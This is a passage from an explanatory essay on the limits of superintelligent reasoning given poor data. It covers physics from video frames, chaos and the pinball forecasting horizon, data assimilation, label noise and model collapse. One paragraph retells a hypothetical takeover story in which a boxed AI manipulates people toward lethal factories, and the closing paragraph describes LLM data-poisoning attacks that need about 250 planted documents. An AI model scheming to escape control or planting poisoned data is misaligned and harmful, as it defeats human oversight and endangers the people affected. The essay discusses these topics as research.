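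titotal agrees that the first few frames are worth a great deal. One image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre shift more than those near its edge, some markings disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. A reasoner could conclude that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame, it could detect acceleration.

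After that, the information gained from each new frame falls quickly because the frames are so strongly correlated. Twenty frames may establish that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, and the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Every frame also comes through the same lens, so more frames would not remove the bias from any undetected distortion. titotal compares this to a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which records many more bits than a cheap camera but hardly any more information about the room.

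Two falling apples even look like evidence against Newton. His law implies that they attract each other, but on video they fall side by side without visibly approaching. The attraction is far too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, the force is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared. titotal's figure is about ten times too small, so the apples would meet sooner than it implies.

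| Two apples in empty space | titotal | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10^−12 m/s² | 2.7 × 10^−11 m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 1 × 10^−10 m | 1.3 × 10^−9 m |
| Time until they touch | 5 days | a little over a day |

The correction does not weaken the argument. In a half-second fall, gravity would move each apple about 3 × 10^−12 metres towards the other, roughly a thirtieth of the width of a hydrogen atom.

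By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the apples. If the breeze were pure noise with an average of zero, a superintelligence could in principle average it away. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so reducing it to the size of the attraction would take about seven billion squared, or 5 × 10^19, independent observations. At one a second, that would take more than a trillion years.

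Even this assumes that the wind has no bias. titotal points out that two apples side by side change the flow of air around them, which could push them very slightly together. A push one seven-billionth as strong as the breeze would be as large as the gravitational attraction, and averaging would not remove it. Someone with only the video could not tell this push from gravity unless they could also work out the airflow to that accuracy.

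The downward acceleration is easy to see, but it has many possible causes. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or act on some unseen property similar to electric charge. Objects might accelerate downward unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything visible. titotal argues that Occam's razor would favour the alternatives.

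A reasoner that guessed at a distant mass would still need to know how its pull changes with distance. Over a one-metre fall towards the Earth, an inverse-square force grows by about three parts in ten million and an inverse-cube force by about five, a difference no webcam could measure. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is harder still. The classic evidence was a discrepancy of roughly 40 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds near the Sun, which astronomers photographed during an eclipse.

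The shape of the blade of grass also depends on its weight and stiffness, neither of which the picture shows. If both doubled, the blade would bend in exactly the same way, so its shape alone cannot show how strong gravity is.

titotal concludes that physicists found the laws of nature by isolating one variable at a time, usually with equipment they built for the purpose. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, using lead balls of about 160 kilograms. At half a metre, such a ball attracts an apple 1,600 times as strongly as another apple does. That is still about five million times weaker than a breeze, so Cavendish also needed an enclosure to keep out moving air and a very sensitive torsion balance, a rod hanging from a wire that twists under tiny forces. He could also move the heavy balls to the opposite side of the rod, which reversed their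 pull without reversing other steady forces. As titotal puts it, nobody carries out an experiment like this by accident.

Near the end of the post, titotal reveals that both example pictures are computer graphics. The apple comes from an animation and the grass from a modelling project, and the software that made them used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that derived general relativity from these pictures would have found a law that played no part in making them.

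titotal does not claim that experiments must remain slow. A superintelligence with the same experimental results could have worked out the laws far faster than people did, and no real AI would have only two or three frames to learn from. The claim is that it could not have done so without the experiments.

### Replies to titotal

Several readers replied that real pictures contain much more than a falling apple. Shadows show the direction of the light, water drops on the apple bend the light, and the sky and ground show that the world continues beyond the frame. A reasoner that had thought of attraction between masses might then find a large unseen planet quite plausible. Another reader argued that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because a fixed amount of influence spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. titotal agreed that the law would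 be worth considering, but asked what in three frames would show that gravity changes with distance at all.

Others thought that light would be a better route to modern physics than the fall. A camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and from this a superintelligence might infer that the red, green and blue channels measure the same thing at different frequencies. It might then recognise the spectrum of a hot object, whose shape helped lead physicists to quantum theory. titotal replied that a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, and many different spectra produce the same three. One of the readers who had raised the idea agreed that the task would be much easier if the picture came with a reading from a spectrograph, another purpose-built instrument.

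The most important reply distinguishes thinking of a hypothesis from confirming it. The video fits Newton's theory and general relativity equally well, so the choice between them depends on which seemed more plausible beforehand. One reader suggested that a mind used to curved geometry might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory. titotal answered that the simplest program for the video would contain neither theory, only a constant downward acceleration. The reader objected that the easiest law to simulate need not be the simplest law of nature. titotal then granted that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but a reasoner with three frames would not know that physics.

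Yudkowsky had already replied to the complaint that many theories fit the same data. In *Einstein's Speed*, he imagined an alternate Earth where physicists reached general relativity only by repeatedly patching older theories. Those physicists would insist that no one could have found it from Mercury's orbit alone, since many ad hoc theories explain the orbit equally well.

Einstein's path to general relativity supports part of this reply. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) notes that Newton's theory faced no crisis when Einstein began to replace it, and that astronomers blamed its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. But Einstein relied on many earlier experiments. He knew that the measured speed of light does not change with the Earth's motion, and physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. He also needed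 data to reject a wrong answer. His 1913 draft failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and he found the final equations in November 1915 after abandoning it.

titotal and Yudkowsky can therefore both be largely right. A powerful reasoner might think of general relativity after very few observations and still have little reason to rely on it over the many other theories that fit.

### The version about language models

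A related argument supports the view that large language models will level off at human ability. Human text contains mistakes, and a model trained to predict the text will learn the mistakes too. Finzi and colleagues describe the mathematical form of this view before disputing it. If text comes from a distribution Q and a model assigns probabilities P, the model's average log loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

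H(Q) is the uncertainty of the text itself. D(Q‖P) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only if they match exactly. The best possible model is therefore a perfect copy of the process that produced the text. If people get a type of sum wrong one time in ten, a perfect copy does too.

The data-processing inequality partly supports the same conclusion. A model that learns about the world only from text cannot contain more information about it than the text does, so it cannot learn facts that left no trace in anything people wrote. But it could still know more than any one writer, because the text combines the observations of millions of people. It might also draw conclusions that people have not drawn, because some information in the text may be hard for people to extract. Finzi and colleagues report experiments in which models learned strategies that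 the program generating their data never used.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a different objection. He thinks a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but could not have invented those assumptions. Newton's theory made almost no prediction errors, so a system that learns by reducing such errors would have had no reason to replace it. It might have explained the remaining error by adding an undiscovered planet, as astronomers did. Zahavy proposes training AI on physically consistent simulations of the world as well as on text. His paper argues from history and reports no experiment on whether a model can invent such assumptions.

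Einstein's example also counts against the broader claim that the limit comes from the data. Other physicists of the time had much the same evidence, but he found the theory. They lacked the right idea, which better reasoning might have supplied.

The dispute about language models involves two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that a model can have no information about what its training data leave wholly undetermined, which follows from the data-processing inequality. The stronger claim is that a model's answers can be no more accurate than the human answers it learned from. Whether this is true depends on how the human errors are distributed and how the model produces its answers, and experiments can test it.

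## The case that chaos sets a low ceiling on forecasting

A reasoner with poor data can often build a better instrument, as Cavendish did, but in a chaotic system even a huge improvement in the data extends the forecast only slightly. Heninger and Johnson used this fact in a 2023 investigation for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. They argued that no amount of intelligence can raise the ceiling on some forecasts people care about.

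### Headroom and low ceilings

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson give two reasons a task might have little of it. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nothing could do it well, which they call a low ceiling. Chess fits neither description. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that the best chess program has been better than the best human since 1997, so human players were clearly not near the ceiling. Its example of a low ceiling is planning a pinball shot in which the ball bounces more than a few times.

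Heninger and Johnson also wrote the page, which begins with a kind of story they had heard but never found in print. An AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call such a plan ridiculous because the chain would at some point pass through a chaotic system and become unpredictable.

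They add that few people's worries about AI depend on a plan like this. Headroom above human ability matters more, because it affects whether people could resist a hostile superintelligence. Humans might not be at much of a disadvantage if they were already near the ceiling in many important skills, perhaps with the help of narrower AI systems.

It is often hard to tell whether people do a task badly because it is impossible or because they are not clever enough. The horizon formula can settle this for some forecasts of chaotic systems, because it applies to every forecaster.

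### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example simple enough to calculate by hand. It includes only the three round disks near the top of a pinball machine, each with radius R, with neighbouring disks at least L apart. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball loses no energy when it bounces, and the player tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

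Two balls that hit a flat wall on parallel paths leave on parallel paths. A disk separates them because its surface curves. Suppose the first ball's path would miss the centre of the disk by a distance b. The ball hits the disk where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ. A second ball travels parallel to it, a tiny distance db to one side, and hits where the tilt differs by dθ. The two differences are related by

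db = R cos θ dθ

Reflection doubles the difference in angle, so the balls leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. After crossing a gap of at least L, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives the error at the next disk:

db₁ ≥ 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

Because cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, which makes the factor 5. Over 12 bounces, the error grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error of 10^−10 metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the centre of a disk could miss it.

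This estimate slightly overstates how many bounces a forecaster can predict, because it ignores errors in the ball's direction and the small distance between the two balls when they hit the disk. Including that distance raises the factor for a central hit to 1 + 2L/R, or 6, and an error the width of an atom then grows to the radius of a disk in about 11 bounces.

If each bounce multiplies the error by Heninger's factor of 5, an initial error δ reaches the disk radius R after ln(R/δ)/ln 5 bounces. This is the horizon formula with a growth rate of ln 5 per bounce.

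| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | about 2 |
| 0.1 millimetres | about 3 |
| 1 micrometre | about 6 |
| 10^−10 metres (an atom's width) | about 12 |

Someone who knows the ball's position to 0.1 millimetres, about the width of a hair, can predict about three bounces. Each extra decimal digit of precision adds only 1.4 bounces, so a measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast to about twelve. Heninger grants that a superintelligence might predict the ball's path better than people can after eight bounces if it could design sharper cameras or more precise balls and boards. Predicting eight bounces would require knowing the initial position to within about 50 nanometres, a tenth of the wavelength of green light.

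Reasoning alone adds very little to the forecast. If a person and a superintelligence each have one measurement accurate to 0.1 millimetres, neither can predict more than about three bounces. A superintelligence might average many readings from a film of the ball, but it would need about a trillion independent readings to predict twelve bounces.

### The quantum limit

Heninger presents twelve bounces as an absolute limit, whatever the forecaster's intelligence or technology. He bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the product of the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10^−34 joule-seconds. He argues that locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width would make its velocity so uncertain that the forecast would fail after a similar number of bounces.

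The uncertainty principle does not limit a forecaster to locating something as heavy as a pinball to within an atom's width. A steel pinball weighs about 80 grams, so fixing its position that precisely would make its velocity uncertain by only about 7 × 10^−24 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the ball crosses a 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second, and in that time the velocity uncertainty would add only about 3 × 10^−25 metres to the uncertainty in its position. The forecaster could locate the ball far more precisely before the uncertainty in velocity began to matter.

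Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the best compromise between the two uncertainties for colliding billiard balls. If a ball of mass m and speed v has a position uncertainty of a, its uncertain velocity adds a sideways drift of ħl/(2mva) by the time it has travelled a distance l. For two such balls, the uncertainty in where they collide is

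Δb = √2 [a + ħl/(2mva)]

The total error is the sum of a and the drift. Reducing a increases the drift, so the total is smallest when the two are equal. For an 80-gram ball, a 5 cm gap and a speed of 1 metre per second, the smallest total is about 1.6 × 10^−17 metres, a hundredth of the width of a proton. If this error grows fivefold at each bounce, it reaches 2 cm after about 22 bounces, or after about 19 if it grows sixfold.

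Albrecht and Phillips found that quantum uncertainty would dominate a game of billiards after 8 collisions and a ride in bumper cars after 25. Billiards gets there sooner mainly because the balls are small and travel about a metre between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by about 70.

Physicists already track heavy objects with far better than atomic precision. The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves by using lasers to follow the movements of 40-kilogram mirrors. *Newton's equations from quantum mechanics for a macroscopic body in the vacuum* (2022) puts these movements at about 10^−18 metres, a hundred million times smaller than an atom. Quantum mechanics does affect such measurements. *Quantum noise in gravitational-wave interferometers* explains that the light used to measure a mirror's position also gives the mirror an unknown push, which makes its later position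 less certain. This push matters less for heavier mirrors. Yu, McCuller and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum correlations between the light and kilogram-mass mirrors of LIGO*, detected the push's effect on the mirrors and used specially prepared light to reduce the quantum part of the noise to about 70 percent of the usual limit.

LIGO's task is easier than the pinball forecaster's in one way, because it measures changes in the distance between mirrors hanging in a vacuum, while the forecaster must know exactly where a steel ball will touch a disk. The ball and disk are both rough on the scale of atoms, and their atoms vibrate with heat. In practice, the limit could therefore be closer to 12 bounces than to 22. But the uncertainty principle would not be the reason, so Heninger's argument would no longer show that better technology could never predict more bounces.

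The correction changes the number of predictable bounces, but that number still grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Knowing the starting position to the quantum limit instead of to an atom's width is about six million times more precise, yet it adds only about ten bounces. A full quantum description of the ball would not extend the prediction further. Heninger explains that the centre of the ball's wave function follows the classical path while its width grows at the same rate as a classical error. Once the wave function has spread across the table, it gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

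For molecules, the quantum limit comes much sooner. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that after at most about one collision in air or water, quantum uncertainty makes it unclear which molecules will collide next. They also claim that every successful use of probability ultimately depends on quantum uncertainty, including the even odds of a coin toss. In their example, random molecular motion in the nervous system changes the timing of the toss and catch by about a millisecond, which alters the coin's final position by half a turn. But their coin spins more than 600 times a second and would rise about five metres. At the 55 turns a second typical of amateurs, the same timing error would alter the position by only about a twenty-fifth of a turn, which would rarely change the result.

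### How low is low?

One commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* asked why it matters that the answer was 12 bounces rather than 13 or 120. The calculation proves that a ceiling exists, but whether it is low depends on what the forecast is for. Neither a human nor a superintelligence can predict 30 bounces. But if a task requires predicting only five, a gain of two bounces could be decisive, because a forecaster who can measure to 6 micrometres will succeed where one who can measure only to 0.1 millimetres will fail. The calculation doesn't show whether a good player needs such forecasts at all.

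A commenter on Heninger and Johnson objected that they had combined two claims, that a superintelligence would not be omniscient and that it would have little room to surpass humans. The commenter accepted the first but not the second, because an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually capable people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, would have an enormous advantage without being able to predict everything. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* likewise grants that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would keep it from outsmarting humanity.

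How much chaos limits forecasting also depends on the speed of the system. AI Impacts suggests that the slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but that an error would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). Chaos would then be no obstacle to forecasting the mantle's movement over a human lifetime. Bad forecasts over that period must have another cause, such as poor measurements, and a better forecaster might do much better.

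Heninger and Johnson acknowledge limits to the argument. Many of the systems people care about have many variables, which makes it hard to prove whether and when they are chaotic. This is especially true of the human brain, their main interest. Engineers can also sometimes remove the chaos from a system or choose which chaotic pattern it follows. AI Impacts therefore expects fewer systems to be truly unpredictable than to be chaotic.

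### When the statistics fail too

The ceiling applies to forecasts of exactly what will happen, not to long-run statistics. A pinball designer could simulate thousands of games to learn how long the ball usually stays among the disks, but still be unable to predict any single game. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than people do.

Predictable statistics also let a forecaster ignore the details when modelling something larger. No one can follow the molecules in a gas for long, but an engineer needs only averages such as temperature and pressure. Heninger and Johnson call this coarse-graining.

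Changes to the pinball table illustrate the two cases in which even the statistics may be unpredictable. For non-stationary chaos, suppose that each time a pinball hit a disk, it moved the disk slightly. The odds would then drift from game to game in a way that depended on the details of every earlier bounce. For multistable chaos, suppose that a ball could fall into either of two separate playing areas and never leave. Its long-run behaviour would depend on which area it entered, and a difference in the launch too small to measure could decide that. Someone who had watched many launches might know how often the ball entered each area, but not which statistics would apply to the next ball.

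Heninger and Johnson give the energy spectrum of a fluid as an example of a pattern that can persist even in these cases. The spectrum describes how a turbulent flow divides its energy between large and small swirls.

### Diminishing returns for longer plans

A more moderate version of the argument is only that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this case in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that forecasting further ahead takes more skill and gives less accurate results, until even the most sophisticated forecaster can do no better than a simple rule of thumb. They claim that small differences at the start can have large effects later, but not that companies or countries meet the formal definition of chaos. They also say that their claims are not mathematically proven.

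Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect an AI engineer to be far better than an unaided human engineer, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one. An engineer's work can be judged on its own merits soon after it is finished, while a company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail and depends on many people who are hard to predict. If they are right, a hostile AI with long-term goals would not easily defeat humans helped by AI systems built for shorter tasks.

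Their evidence includes Swedish men's scores on cognitive tests taken for entry to the army, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compared across occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
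| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman count politicians and chief executives as having the longest horizons, and these groups score lower than the others. The chief executives of the largest firms nevertheless earn about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership mainly required the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They doubt that companies could do much better by hiring cleverer executives, since companies paying this much would already have a strong reason to find them.

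The data are weak evidence for this theory. Doctors do not come from the top 0.1 percent either, so the same test would imply that intelligence is not the key to medicine. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as having a longer horizon, so their theory would suggest that chief executives' average scores fall as firm size increases, but they rise. All the scores fall within the ordinary human range, so they show little about a reasoner far outside it.

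One reader disputed how Barak and Edelman sorted occupations. Scientists can pursue programmes that take decades, such as Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually completed. Many companies, though, focus on the next quarter, and many politicians on the next election. Another reader pointed out that an AI would need only one long-term plan that worked, so showing that most such plans fail would not be enough.

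AI Impacts thinks the argument is partly right but would change it in two ways. First, the relevant horizon depends on how chaotic or complex a system is as well as on the length of time. Second, performing as well as possible in a chaotic system can still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and use, though each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. These diminishing returns could explain the Swedish scores if companies have to trade intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts also doubts that humans with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. In its view, Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller advantage for superintelligence, but do not show that the advantage would be close to zero.

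### The marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats chaos as one of several things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Hiring more pilots does not help an air force that has run out of planes, and Amodei applies this idea from economics to intelligence. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what period, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence.

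He lists five factors that may limit even a very intelligent AI. Processes in the outside world take time, so an experiment on living cells may take days however clever the experimenter is. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are inherently complex or chaotic. Human laws and habits also impose limits, as do physical laws, which cannot be broken.

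Amodei expects even an incredibly powerful AI to predict a chaotic system such as the three-body problem only marginally further ahead, in general, than people and computers can today. This follows from the horizon formula. If an enormous increase in computing power reduced every error in a forecast a millionfold, the horizon would grow by ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 14 times the period in which an error grows by a factor of e. Amodei adds that measurement errors may reduce the gain further, since more computing power does not remove them.

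Amodei thinks it equally implausible that a superintelligence would transform the world in days and that it would add very little. He expects high returns in biology, because a few discoveries, often made by the same few people, account for much of the progress. Bacteria's CRISPR system, for example, had been known since the 1980s, but researchers took about another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. He presents this as an informed guess, and he runs a company that sells AI.

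Amodei also answers the "garbage in, garbage out" objection that biologists often make to AI. He agrees that better analysis cannot improve existing data, but he expects a powerful AI to design experiments, direct laboratory work and invent new ways of measuring. Over time, he argues, intelligence could find ways around many of the factors that limit it at first, for instance by speeding up the construction of a larger particle accelerator. But new instruments help much less with chaos than with missing data. A millionfold improvement in precision might decide between two theories in physics, but it would extend the forecast in Heninger's game by fewer than nine bounces.

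## What computation can and cannot recover from bad data

Amodei and titotal expect a powerful AI that lacks good data to collect some. How much it could achieve with only the data it has depends on what is wrong with that data. Suppose an AI must use a mill's records to work out how much flour each bag contained.

| Fault in the data | Example | What the AI can do with the records alone |
|---|---|---|
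| Noise | The weights scatter around the true values | Reduce the error by averaging, if there are enough independent readings |
| Bias | Every weight is 5 grams too high | Nothing, unless something else it knows contradicts the weights |
| No relevant information | The records list the bags' colours but not their weights | Fall back on what bags of flour usually weigh |
| Falsification | The miller wrote 1,000 grams for every bag | Perhaps expose the fraud, but not recover the true weights |

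Real data often have several of these faults at once, and repairing one can make another worse.

### Combining a forecast with a reading

Data assimilation combines a model's forecast with new measurements to estimate a system's present state. Weather services do this several times a day. Suppose a model forecasts that a lake's temperature is 20 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 23 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent and neither source has a bias, the best weighted average gives the reading a weight of

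K = 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

The estimate starts from the forecast and moves 80 percent of the way to the reading:

20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4

The combined estimate has a squared error of 0.2² × 2² + 0.8² × 1² = 0.8, so its typical error is √0.8, or about 0.9 degrees. The forecast's typical error is twice the thermometer's, but including the forecast still improves the result. This weighted average is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

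The calculation depends on knowing how large the errors are. In the table below, the forecast's true error is always 2 degrees, but the calculation may use a different value.

| Assumed error of the forecast | Weight on the reading | Estimate | Error the model reports | True typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.80 | 22.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 20.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
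| 0.1 | 0.01 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Overestimating the forecast's error does little harm, because the model then relies almost entirely on the thermometer. Underestimating it does much more harm. When the forecast's error is set too low, at half a degree, the model's estimates are less accurate than the thermometer alone, and their calculated error is less than a third of the true error.

A careful reasoner could notice this mistake by comparing forecasts with readings. The typical difference should be √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 degrees, but an assumed forecast error of 0.5 implies only 1.1. A few dozen readings would show that either the forecast error or the thermometer error was larger than assumed. They would not show which error it was, because the size of the differences depends only on the sum of the two squared errors. Similarly, if the thermometer is biased and always reads 2 degrees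 too high, the estimate is 1.6 degrees too high, and the persistent gap between forecasts and readings shows only that one of them is off. A second thermometer of a different make would help to identify which.

Regular readings also make it possible to track a chaotic system. Suppose that errors in the estimate double between one reading and the next. If the squared error after a reading is A, the next forecast has a squared error of 4A, and combining it with a new reading of squared error 1 gives 4A/(4A + 1). This equals A when A is 0.75, so the typical error settles at about 0.87 degrees while the readings continue. Without them, it would grow to about 14 degrees after four more doublings. The calculation assumes that the model's equations are right. If they are wrong and the forecasts are given too much weight, new readings correct the estimate very little, and it can drift away from the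 real system.

### Learning the right answer from wrong ones

Machine learning can recover from even more noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still recognised more than 90 percent of new digits.

If 101 pictures of a 3 include one labelled correctly and 100 labelled with random digits, about 11 of the labels will be "3" and about 10 will be each of the other digits. Because the right answer is slightly more common than any other, a network with enough examples can learn it. Identifying the right digit for a single picture from its labels alone, with reasonable confidence, would take roughly 8,500 labels. Rolnick and colleagues found that training on noisier labels required more data, but a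 manageable amount. If labellers instead wrote "8" for most of the 3s, the network would learn to classify them as 8s, and more labels of the same kind would only make it more confident.

A model can sometimes be more accurate than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models only on records of online games. Models trained on games between players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

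Zhang and colleagues trace the improvement to temperature, a setting that controls how the model chooses among moves. At temperature 1, the model plays moves, including mistakes, at the rates it learned from its training data. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in some position and 20 percent choose each of three mistakes. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 40 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so the model plays the best move 57 percent of the time at T = 0.5 and 99.7 percent at T = 0.1.

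Low-temperature sampling works like a majority vote, so it removes mistakes only when different players make different ones. If 60 percent of players make the same mistake in a position, the model will make it almost every time. Zhang and colleagues blame the third model's failure on a lack of variety among stronger players' moves.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. It can learn which sources are reliable on which subjects, or combine facts that no single source had put together. These methods help with some errors that a vote would leave in place, but the training data must still contain the necessary information.

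A model can also correct its sources if it can work out the answer itself. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a 2026 preprint in which researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined six tests of AI models' ability in physics. Physicists checked 250 answers that the tests had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors by the models. Most of the answers had been marked wrong because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. One model's score on a test called CritPt rose from about 32 percent to 94.4 percent, but the new figure covers only the 54 questions that the researchers kept and counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

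Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports a similar outcome for an OpenAI model that solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. Where its answers differed from the experts', researchers checked the steps and found small calculation errors in some of the experts' solutions. In both cases, the question contained enough information to derive the right answer even when the answer key was wrong. A mistaken measurement is harder to correct because no calculation can replace it.

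### Models that learn from models

Errors can build up when a model's output becomes the next model's training data. Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them and passes on only the new curve. If the new curve's variance is set to the sample's average squared distance from its own mean, it will be on average 1 percent smaller than the previous curve's. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37 percent. Rare values disappear first, because a small sample often contains none of them.

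In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a language model with 125 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Keeping a tenth of the original text in every generation made the decline much smaller.

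Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people rarely throw away all their old data. In their experiments with text, images and molecules, models got worse when each generation's output replaced earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. For linear regression, they calculated that the error from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations if synthetic data replace the real data. If the data accumulate, the batch added in generation i makes up 1/i of the total and adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first batch. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its first-generation value.

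*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) finds that if even a small fixed share of the training data is synthetic, collecting more real and synthetic data in the same proportions eventually stops improving a model, because the bias from the synthetic data remains.

### Filling gaps with guesses

Attempts to clean up noisy data can introduce bias. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes this problem in training talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on English text from before 1931. All of the text had to come from scans of printed pages, and conventional transcription software turned "Emerald City" in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* into "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, training on such transcriptions was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple rules that removed garbled characters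 raised this to about 70 percent.

Newer transcription software, which uses AI models, is more accurate overall, but Levine and colleagues found that it tended to insert modern facts into the old texts. Readers can easily see that "Cit4" is a mistake, but they can't easily spot a fluent sentence that the software made up, so the text becomes less trustworthy even as it looks cleaner. If the ink has faded completely, even a perfect transcriber can only guess from context and should mark the guess.

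Some data look random only because the observer lacks the computing time to find their structure. Finzi and colleagues, whose experiments with cellular automata showed how hard it can be to extract information that is present, propose a way to measure what an observer with limited computing time can learn. Among all the programs that run within the time limit, they look for the one that minimizes the length of the program plus the number of bits needed to record what it fails to predict. The length of that program, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure the observer can find. The remaining bits are what looks random to that observer.

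A good pseudorandom generator can produce a million bits from a secret 128-bit number. An observer who cannot find that number needs about a million bits to describe the output, but one with unlimited time could find it and describe the output in perhaps a few thousand bits, using a short program and the number. More computation can therefore make apparent noise predictable, so a superintelligence could learn from data that people have dismissed as random. More computation cannot make data predictable if they are random for every observer, and an observer who sees no pattern in a file may be unable to tell which kind of data it contains.

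### Falsified data

Falsified data can do more damage than random errors because the person falsifying it can choose the most harmful errors. Language models are trained on text that anyone can publish online, so an attacker can plant documents that make a model misbehave in a particular situation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This held even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

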